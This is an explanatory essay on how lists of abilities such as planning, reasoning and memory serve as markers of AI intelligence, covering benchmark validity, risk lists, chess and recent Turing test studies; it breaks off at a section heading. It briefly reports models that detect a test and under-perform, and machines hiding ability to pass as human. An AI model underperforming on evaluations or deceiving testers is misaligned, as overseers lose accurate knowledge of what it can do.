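# Which abilities are treated as markers of intelligence in AI systems, and how lists of them are used

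## What counts as a marker of intelligence, and what the lists are for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, learning, planning and making sense of what they see. Neither psychologists nor AI researchers have agreed on a definition of intelligence, and they often work from lists of abilities instead. A researcher names several abilities, which serve as markers of intelligence, and treats a machine's possession of them as evidence that it is intelligent. Such lists appear in textbooks, papers from AI companies and, more recently, safety rules. Many of the items recur, including reasoning, planning, memory, perception and an understanding of other people. Some authors also use a list to explain what they mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches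 people across the range of mental work.

### Abilities, performances and benchmark scores

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a two-week trip and it returns an itinerary that works. The itinerary is a single performance. Saying that the system has the ability to plan means that it would do well across many planning tasks, from moving house to scheduling a factory, nearly all of which it has never been given. AI researchers often call an ability a "capability". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as two hundred trips to plan, with one point for each itinerary that meets all the traveller's conditions. The score adds up the system's performances on those two hundred trips only.

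Testers therefore have to infer the ability, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. A correct itinerary may be luck, or the same puzzle may have appeared in the system's training text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, notes that a system can give very different results when testers repeat the same task, particularly a complex task with several steps. Repeating the questions and adding more of them deals with luck, but does less about the choice of questions, which are always a sample from a much larger set. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence about arithmetic with large, awkward numbers.

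Failures are about as hard to interpret as successes. A system may fail because the instructions were unclear or because the scoring program rejected the format of a right answer. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a document for companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI), also mentions models that detect a test and under-perform on it. It uses the term "model elicitation" for the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. A low score is evidence that a system lacks an ability only to the extent that the testers have done this work.

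Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into three parts: the phenomenon of interest, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Someone who reports the result as "mathematical reasoning" is inferring the phenomenon from the metric, and each step of that inference needs an argument. Researchers often omit that argument. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if these were the same thing as capabilities.

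### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things nobody can check directly, such as personality.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample arithmetic problem in which Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of 9 blue pens and two bags of 6 red pens. To work out how many pens she has now, a pupil has to understand the text as well as calculate 22 + 10 + 54 + 12 = 98. Two pupils might each try a hundred such problems. The first understands them all but makes calculation mistakes in thirty. The second, who never miscalculates but is still learning English, gets thirty wrong by misunderstanding the text. Both score 70, so a teacher who treats the score as a measure of arithmetic will judge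 them equal, even though the second pupil would do better on a page of bare sums.

Bean and colleagues recommend much the same remedy for AI benchmarks, which is to test the unwanted skill separately and adjust the score for it. The unwanted skill is often one that an examiner of humans wouldn't think of, such as producing output in a strict format. Burnell and colleagues describe a test of memory for historical events that would instead measure search ability if the system taking it could search the internet.

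An arithmetic test that requires reading can still be valid. Hendrycks and colleagues define arithmetic to include solving word problems, so the question about pens suits their purpose. It is a poor question for someone interested only in calculation. Construct validity is therefore a property of the claim someone draws from a score, and the same benchmark may support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

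Psychologists have developed several checks on a test's validity, and Bean and colleagues apply them to AI. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of something else. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. A test that fails these checks has a weak claim to measure the ability it is named for, though passing them doesn't prove that it does.

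### Three uses of a list, with planning as the example

People draw up lists of abilities to describe the goals of AI research, to assess a particular system, or to judge how much harm a system could do. Planning appears on all three kinds of list, but for a different purpose on each.

AI textbooks divide the task of building an intelligent machine into smaller research problems, including planning, learning, reasoning, language and perception. In the simplest version of planning, called classical planning, a program has a description of the starting situation, a goal, and an exact description of what each possible action will do. It has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, so the program needs some way to avoid checking most of them. In harder versions, the effects of actions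 are uncertain, and the program has to act, check what happened and plan again. A list of this kind identifies problems for researchers to work on, without setting a pass mark or rating existing systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues put planning to the second use, counting it towards a verdict on a system's general intelligence. They propose an AGI score from 0 to 100, in which planning is worth one of the ten points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They define it as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal". Their sample question is a fourteen-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to sixteen days, so both flight days must count for two cities. London has to come second because there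 are no direct flights between the other two cities, and Bucharest has to come last because of the meeting. The traveller therefore spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, days 7 to 10 in London and days 10 to 14 in Bucharest.

Planning is a warning sign on risk lists. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) includes "long-horizon planning" among nine dangerous capabilities, listed because they could contribute to severe harm. A model with this capability makes plans with many interdependent steps, in many fields, and adapts them when obstacles or adversaries get in the way. It can do this in new settings without much trial and error. The *Code of Practice*, a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act, has a similar entry, "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", among fourteen capabilities that companies should consider as possible sources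 of large-scale risk. According to the drafters' statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter with this list concerns only the providers of the most advanced models.

Planning probably belongs on a risk list because it multiplies the effect of other abilities, even though it harms nobody by itself and a system that could not plan would be of little use. Breaking into a defended computer network, for example, takes many steps against people who respond, and Shevlane and colleagues expect the most dangerous scenarios to combine several capabilities. It is hard to say where such a list should stop. Shevlane and colleagues leave out many generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, although they grant that these may matter too. The *Code of Practice* has a broader list that includes tool use and the processing of images and audio.

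A tester cannot simply carry a result over from one use to another. In the trip puzzle, all the facts are on the page and no one is trying to stop the traveller, so a correct solution is little evidence of the kind of planning that worries Shevlane and colleagues. The most serious mistakes also differ. Someone computing an AGI score mainly has to avoid crediting a system with an ability it lacks, while someone judging risk has more to fear from overlooking an ability and so has more reason to put effort into elicitation.

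### Capability and propensity

Writers on AI risk distinguish a capability, what a system is able to do, from a propensity, what it tends to do. A pharmacist, for example, knows which doses would kill a customer, but this is a reason to worry only if the pharmacist is also inclined to use that knowledge. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test for both capabilities and propensities. As a rule of thumb, they also suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

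The *Code of Practice* lists capabilities separately from propensities. The capabilities include the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and the propensities include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as manipulation and deception. Testers have to infer both from behaviour and can mistake one for the other. If a chatbot declines to write a threatening letter, its refusal is evidence about its propensities but almost no evidence about whether it could write the letter.

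Lists of markers of intelligence consist mainly of capabilities. Burnell and colleagues explicitly leave propensities out of their framework, though they say propensities matter for safety. The distinction between the two is not always clear. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as if they were facts. The *Code of Practice* classes this as a propensity, while Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding it as an ability, one part of retrieving things from memory.

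### The two meanings of manipulation

"Manipulation" has two different meanings in this literature. Object manipulation means handling and moving physical things, as when a robot arm picks up a cup. Manipulation of people means changing what they believe or do in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. A salesman who invents a deadline so that the customer has no time to think is manipulating, whereas a doctor who shows a patient an X-ray and recommends an operation is persuading.

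Burnell and colleagues use "manipulate" in the first sense, for actions that "manipulate the environment", and the heading covers controlling a robot body, controlling a computer and using tools. They list influence over people separately, as persuasion and deception, two social skills that they say could count as harmful depending on the context. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure mental ability, not physical movement. They do write of manipulating numbers and information, which is a looser sense of the word.

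In safety documents, "manipulation" nearly always means influencing people. Shevlane and colleagues have a joint entry for persuasion and manipulation, which covers shaping people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and getting them to do things they otherwise would not. The entry does not separate honest argument from trickery. The *Code of Practice* also names persuasion and manipulation together as capabilities, but it describes the risk of "harmful manipulation" more narrowly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code lists control of physical systems separately. When "manipulation" appears on a list, readers have to check the definition, or the neighbouring items if there is none, to learn whether it means handling objects or influencing people.

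### What a system accomplishes, and how

Burnell and colleagues state that their list describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Most lists work this way. A program might solve the trip puzzle by trying all six orders of the three cities, while a person might look at a map. Both would get credit for the same itinerary. Testers can therefore use one list for people and for machines built in very different ways, without arguing about whether a machine "really" plans.

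The drawback matters when someone wants to predict what the system will do next. Trying every order of visiting the cities works for three cities, but ten cities can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, and a program that checks each one may be too slow where a person with a map would still manage. Two systems with equal scores can therefore perform quite differently on harder tasks.

Perhaps for this reason, the lists do include some conditions on how a system gets its answer. Burnell and colleagues remark that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues require reasoning problems that cannot be solved by learned habits alone, and they prefer tests that a system cannot pass by using one ability to compensate for the lack of another. A tester who sees only the answer can enforce these conditions at best indirectly, for instance by making sure that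 the problems are new.

### AGI as a disputed term

Definitions of AGI differ in substance as well as in wording. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do the work of human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg coined the term again, independently, in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. Hendrycks and colleagues, who call the term "nebulous", define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They add that their definition does not measure economic value or directly predict how much work AI will automate.

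A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a system that answered every question as well as an educated adult, but did nothing unless asked, would plausibly count as AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but probably not under the one in Goertzel's book, which requires autonomy. A statement that AGI has arrived, or is decades off, therefore means little until the speaker says which definition they are using.

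Lists help with part of this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge rival claims about AGI, credits the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues with taking its headings from an existing theory of human abilities, so nobody can quietly drop the headings on which a favoured system does badly. The paper also points out that the definition does not specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. Two people could therefore accept the whole list and every score on it, and still disagree about whether a system that acts only when prompted qualifies.

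## How abilities have joined and left the lists since 1950

Researchers were listing the abilities an intelligent machine would need long before they argued over definitions of AGI. They wrote the early lists for very different purposes, which explains much of what each list includes or omits. Many of the early items still appear on lists today. People once took winning at chess and passing for human in conversation as strong evidence of intelligence, but both lost much of that standing around the time machines managed them.

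### Turing's collection of objections

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to accept that computers could behave intelligently. His friend Robin Gandy later said that Turing meant *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) more as "propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy. So the paper lists abilities that Turing's opponents said machines would never have. These opponents granted that machines could do many things but said that no machine would ever do X. Turing gave sixteen examples of X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

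Turing complained that people seldom gave reasons for claiming that machines could never do certain things. He suspected that they were generalising from the narrow, single-purpose machines they had seen, and that many of the supposed limits came from those machines' small storage. Some people thought an interrogator could expose a machine by setting it sums, since it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine programmed to pass as human would make mistakes on purpose. Others claimed that a machine could not be the subject of its own thought, and he answered that a program might predict the effects of changes to its own structure. He thought it would be idiotic to try to make a machine enjoy strawberries, but allowed that the lack of such pleasures might get in the way of friendship between machines and people.

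Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things rarely impressed anyone, because the method had to be mechanical and people thought any mechanical method "rather base". This is an early description of what writers now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler later summed up the effect by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

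### Research programmes from 1955 to 1971

The next list appeared in a research plan, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten researchers to work together for two months the following summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these by the end of the summer.

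McCarthy and colleagues' seven headings mix abilities with the means of producing them. Language, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity are abilities. The other three headings cover programming computers, networks of artificial neurons, and a theory of how much work a calculation requires. McCarthy and colleagues guessed that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by including some randomness, guided by intuition, and they called this guess "clearly incomplete".

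By 1961 a few programs could play games, prove simple theorems and tell handwritten letters apart. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. It treated the first four as ways of dealing with one difficulty, that most problems have too many possible answers for a program to try them all. Minsky put the number of move choices at about 10<sup>40</sup> in draughts and about 10<sup>120</sup> in chess. Pattern recognition lets a program identify the kind of problem it faces and try only suitable methods. Learning lets it use the results of earlier attempts.

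Planning reduces search the most. If a program has ten options at each step and needs twenty steps to reach its goal, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible paths. If it can first identify four evenly spaced points along the way, it needs five searches of four steps each, with 10<sup>4</sup> paths per search, for a total of 50,000. Minsky concluded that practically any ability to plan is worth having for hard problems, even if most of the plans fail.

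Induction, the fifth area, has a different role from the other four. Minsky imagined placing a machine in an unfamiliar environment and asking it to find regularities there, so that it could make general statements about events it had not yet recorded. He also listed topics he had left out, including logic and language.

Minsky thought "intelligence" was mostly a label for performances that people "happen to respect, but do not understand", and he didn't believe it resided in any of the five. He compared it with mathematical proofs, which tend to look trivial once understood. On this view, abilities are bound to leave the list as science explains them, and he expected human thought to stop seeming intelligent too if anyone ever explained it.

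His division did not last long as a way of organising research. In its *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request to a US military research agency, the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that it could no longer separate programs cleanly into parts such as pattern recognition, learning and planning. In a program that coordinated a camera and a mechanical hand, for instance, events at one level had to be dealt with at others. The laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* of 1971 listed robotics, vision and mechanical manipulation among its main concerns.

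### A textbook list and a list for human-level AI

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 1995. They derive a list of abilities from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. To pass, they argue, the machine would need to process language, store what it knows, reason with that knowledge, and learn. An extended version, the "total Turing test", adds a video signal and physical objects, so the machine would also need computer vision and robotics. They remark that these six disciplines make up most of AI. The list helps students see how the book's subjects fit together.

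"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" (2012), by Sam Adams and eleven colleagues, is closer in purpose to present-day lists. Its authors favoured very different designs for an intelligent machine but hoped to agree at least on what such a machine should be able to do. They drew on research into human development to identify fourteen areas of competence, each with several sub-items. They also proposed settings in which to observe these abilities together, including a preschool, a school and an unfamiliar house where a robot has to make a cup of coffee.

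The five lists overlap less than one might expect.

| Ability | Turing, 1950 | Dartmouth, 1955 | Minsky, 1961 | Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Adams and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | learning from experience | self-improvement | learning | machine learning | learning |
| Language | using words properly | using a language | – | natural language processing | communication |
| Reasoning | – | solving problems reserved for humans | induction | automated reasoning | reasoning |
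| Planning | – | – | planning | – | planning |
| Memory and knowledge | – | – | – | knowledge representation | memory |
| Perception | – | – | pattern recognition | computer vision | perception |
| Moving and handling objects | – | – | – | robotics | actuation |
| Originality | doing something really new | randomness and creativity | – | – | building and creation |
| Social and emotional abilities | kindness, friendliness, falling in love | – | – | – | social interaction, emotion |
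| Self-knowledge | being the subject of its own thought | – | models of oneself, under induction | – | modelling self and other |
| Economy of calculation | – | size of a calculation | search | – | – |

Only learning appears in all five columns. Search, in the last row, does not appear after 1961, probably because it is a method and later authors preferred to list what a system achieves. Perception and the handling of objects were added late. Early researchers had underestimated how hard these would be for machines. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

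Turing's opponents thought social and emotional abilities were decisive, yet these abilities don't appear again as headings until 2012. The Computer History Museum blames the philosophical tradition in which the pioneers of AI worked, which ranked logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence. That is probably part of the reason, but the purpose of the lists also matters. Nobody in 1961 had a program that could sensibly be judged on kindness, and Minsky was writing about problems on which people could then make progress.

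### How chess lost its standing

Chess served for decades as the main test of machine reasoning and planning, though it appears in none of these lists because it is a single task. According to the historian Nathan Ensmenger, people had long seen chess as the highest form of human thought, and a machine that played well seemed likely to share whatever made good players clever. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon claimed that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor".

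Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that chess also had practical advantages for researchers. (Drosophila is the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work.) Chess players already had a notation that suited computers, a large store of recorded games, a circuit of tournaments and a numerical rating system. Researchers could therefore show steady, measurable improvement, which colleagues working on language could not.

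In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) hoped that work on chess would help solve more significant problems. He wrote that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a successful program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their concept of thinking. These were also the two possible reactions when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

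Shannon distinguished two kinds of chess program. The first examines every line of play to a certain depth. The second uses knowledge of the game to pick out a few promising lines, much as people do. He thought the second approach was better, but the program he described in detail was of the first kind and used a procedure called minimax. Suppose White is choosing between two moves. After the first, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to +1 and 0. Black will presumably choose whichever reply is worse for White, so White's first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0. White therefore plays the second. A computer applies the same rule to millions of positions, alternating between the best choice for White and the best for Black, and it needs knowledge of chess mainly to score the final positions.

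Minimax was easy to program and improved as computers got faster. According to Ensmenger, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach once minimax programs began to win the computer chess championships of the early 1970s. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions per second, won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Deep Blue's victory changed few minds about machine intelligence. Later research found that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely instead on recognising patterns, so Deep Blue had revealed little about how they think. It also couldn't do anything except play chess. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth proposers, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which he wrote would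 have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat all human players by being good at chess alone, and that any program able to beat them would have general intelligence. He later concluded that chess didn't require thought after all. It was possible to bypass deep thinking in chess, he said, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, but the newspaper article he cites is from 1996, when Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in one game and lost the match. Hofstadter acknowledged that Deep Blue had refuted his prediction.

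### The Turing test after machines began to pass

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they were in a similar game between a man and a woman. He also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you? (2026)* correctly separates this forecast from the criterion, though people often treat the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark.

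Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-known recent tests. They began with a simpler version in which each judge talks to one partner, human or machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), a public online experiment, judges accepted OpenAI's GPT-4 as human in 49.7% of games when it was given the most successful set of instructions, and accepted real people in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Judges still accepted people as human more often than GPT-4, but they were right about GPT-4 only about half the time.

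In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) then used Turing's three-party arrangement, which is probably harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge had five minutes to message both partners on a split screen. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the language models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They gave the others some background information and told them only to convince the judge that they were human. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could catch a weak opponent. They analysed 1,023 games, and the percentages are the share in which the judge took the machine for the human.

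| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than that in both groups, so they were more likely to take it for the human than the actual person. With the same persona, Llama 3.1 was statistically indistinguishable from people among the students, and judges on Prolific picked it more often than the actual person. Turing's forecast was only that judges would be wrong in at least 30% of games, and on the combined figures GPT-4.5 and Llama met that threshold even without a persona.

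These results are much better evidence of an ability to imitate people than of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either set of instructions, but it succeeded twice as often when they described a character to play. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could write computer programs and ELIZA could do little except turn a person's words back into questions. The judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The reasons they gave for their decisions were most often about style. Some of the more accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that a partner did not know something any AI should know, so Turing was right to expect a successful machine to hide some of its ability.

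The result has held up in a different language, although on a small sample. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test in Finnish that the researchers predicted ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Finnish is scarce in training text, and its everyday form differs a good deal from the written one. The researchers had the model write its own instructions from the game description given to human players, rather than writing a persona for it. Judges had no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

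That is close to pure guessing, but with 36 games, the figures Segersven and Henttonen give are also compatible with judges who would be right about twice as often as wrong over many more games. The study also found that judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, and especially on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Questions about the known weaknesses of language models worked better, though there were few cases.

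Recent tests have had mixed results. Jones and Bergen mention three-party experiments with older models in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. *Who are you?* cites a game with over 1.5 million players, who had two minutes to talk to one partner. They guessed correctly in 60% of the games in which the partner was a bot. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions, judges and time limit that was tested.

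Researchers have found other uses for the test. Jones and Bergen treat it as a measure of a machine's ability to deceive and to stand in for a person unnoticed. Segersven and Henttonen use it to study whether an outsider can pass as a member of a social group. Gonçalves (2025) still defends the original idea. His paper, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, replies to six common complaints, including that the test encourages trickery and that people are too easy to fool. He traces the complaints largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and reinterpreted the test, and argues that several of them fail as criticisms of what Turing wrote.

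### "Sparks" and the psychologists' definition

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from psychology, using a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* statement signed by Linda Gottfredson and 51 other researchers and reprinted in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

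Bubeck and colleagues used this as a loose checklist. They gave GPT-4 tasks that they thought were unlikely to be in its training data, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They were impressed by its range and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete version of an AGI. They also reported that it failed parts of their own definition. GPT-4 was weak at tasks that required it to plan an answer before starting to write, and it arguably could not learn from experience at all, since it kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

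Critics objected mainly to the evidence. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so nobody outside the company could tell whether an impressive answer was new or partly reproduced from the training data. Other researchers could not repeat the experiments because they had no access to the version Microsoft had used. Bubeck and colleagues had called their own approach subjective and informal. Some critics objected to the source of the definition, because Gottfredson's statement was part of the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and social class, and also includes claims about average IQ differences between racial groups.

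Anyone who applies the definition to a machine also has to decide how much planning or learning is enough and what to do when one item is missing, because the definition covers neither. Gottfredson and her colleagues were describing how people differ, and nearly every adult can plan and learn to some degree, so they had no need to set a threshold.

### Moving goalposts or weak tests

Defenders of AI say that critics repeatedly name something machines cannot do, then announce that it never required intelligence once a machine does it. They have some good examples, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged for him to play a newer program, which beat him, and they celebrated this as an answer to his criticism of the whole field. Ensmenger thinks the game had no bearing on Dreyfus's larger argument,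 and that seems right, but Dreyfus had little ground to object when people drew conclusions from the win, because he had mocked the earlier program for losing.

The other explanation is that the tests were weak and nobody could know this until a machine passed them. In people, skill at chess comes with memory, concentration and the ability to learn, so it seemed natural to treat it as a sign of all three. Deep Blue showed that a machine could have the skill without the rest. Someone who then stops treating chess as a marker is correcting a mistake about chess, not necessarily changing their standard for intelligence.

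Both things could happen, and one can often tell which did by looking at what people said beforehand. Newell and Simon argued in 1958 that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons and that its value lay in simulating human thought. A person who held that view could reject Deep Blue in 1997 without changing their standard. Jones and Bergen cite objections from as early as 1964 that the Turing test might be too easy because judges make mistakes. A critic who accepted the test until GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, and only then found faults in it, would need to explain why they hadn't raised them earlier.

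A second kind of evidence is what else the successful system can do. If chess measured general reasoning, programs that play better chess should also do better on other reasoning problems. By this check, chess has very poor convergent validity. The Turing test also does poorly, since GPT-4o and ELIZA got almost the same score. If a test predicted performance on a wide range of new tasks, and people still dismissed it once machines passed, that would be good evidence of the AI effect.

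Researchers could also test the AI effect directly by giving two groups of people the same record of a program's successes and failures, but telling only one group how the program works. Both groups would then rate the program's intelligence and predict how well it will do on new tasks. If the people who know the method give lower ratings but make the same predictions, they are reacting merely to having an explanation, as Turing and Minsky described. If they also predict worse performance, and their predictions are more accurate, they have learned something about the program's limits from knowing how it works.

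The evidence seems to me to suggest that chess and the Turing test were weak tests of intelligence. The Microsoft paper is a harder case because the abilities it lists, such as reasoning and planning, are still on everyone's list. The argument was about whether GPT-4 had them and to what degree.

Ensmenger reports that some researchers hoped the Asian board game Go would be a better test than chess, since it has too many possible moves for minimax to be much use, and that the best programs in 2011 still played like advanced amateurs. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo could not hold a conversation, so Go was also a poor guide to a program's general intelligence, but it was a better guide than chess to the value of the program's method. AlphaGo relied on neural networks that learned from examples and practice. Researchers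 have since used such networks for language, images and much else, whereas they never found comparable uses for minimax outside games.

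## Three current lists drawn from human psychology

Chess, Go and the Turing test each measured one kind of performance. Three more recent lists are meant to cover the whole range of human mental ability, and all of them take most of their headings from research on people. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published nine scales in June 2025. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition of AGI that the pen and trip puzzles come from, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the third list. The three groups borrowed from different parts of psychology and for different purposes, so an ability with its own heading on one list may be a small item on another, or missing.

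### How psychologists built CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory rests on Charles Spearman's observation, published in 1904, that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain these correlations.

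Suppose a psychologist gives a large group of adults four tests, on vocabulary, general knowledge, pattern puzzles and number series. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and so do the puzzles and the number series. Every other pair correlates at 0.4. If a single factor explained these correlations, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their "loadings", which measure how strongly each test reflects the factor. Multiplying the vocabulary–knowledge correlation by the puzzles–series correlation would then give the same answer as multiplying vocabulary–puzzles by knowledge–series, because both products contain the same four loadings. But the first product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a single factor can't explain the correlations.

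Two factors are enough, one for each pair of tests. If both tests in a pair reflect their factor equally, each has a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84. To produce correlations of 0.4 across the pairs, the two factors must correlate at 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. This means that people who know a lot also tend to be good at puzzles, and the psychologist can add a general factor to account for that. This gives a hierarchy with four tests at the bottom, two broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top.

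In the 1940s Cattell proposed a similar division between "fluid" ability, used to solve unfamiliar problems, and "crystallised" ability, made up of acquired knowledge and skills. His student Horn added other broad abilities, such as visual processing and speed. In 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results, which he arranged in three layers: dozens of narrow abilities, eight broad ones and a general factor. Kevin McGrew later combined Cattell and Horn's scheme with Carroll's into CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, report that by the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time followed the theory, openly or not.

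Factor analysis has two limitations that matter when someone applies its results to machines. It can only sort the tests that psychologists chose to give. It also relies on differences between people, so an ability that everyone in the group has to the same degree doesn't show up in the correlations, however important it is. Psychologists also disagree about CHC theory itself. Carroll accepted a general ability at the top, but Horn did not. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that the evidence for many of the separate broad abilities is weaker than the test publishers suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the "most empirically validated model of human intelligence", but refer readers to that critique.

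### Ten equally weighted domains

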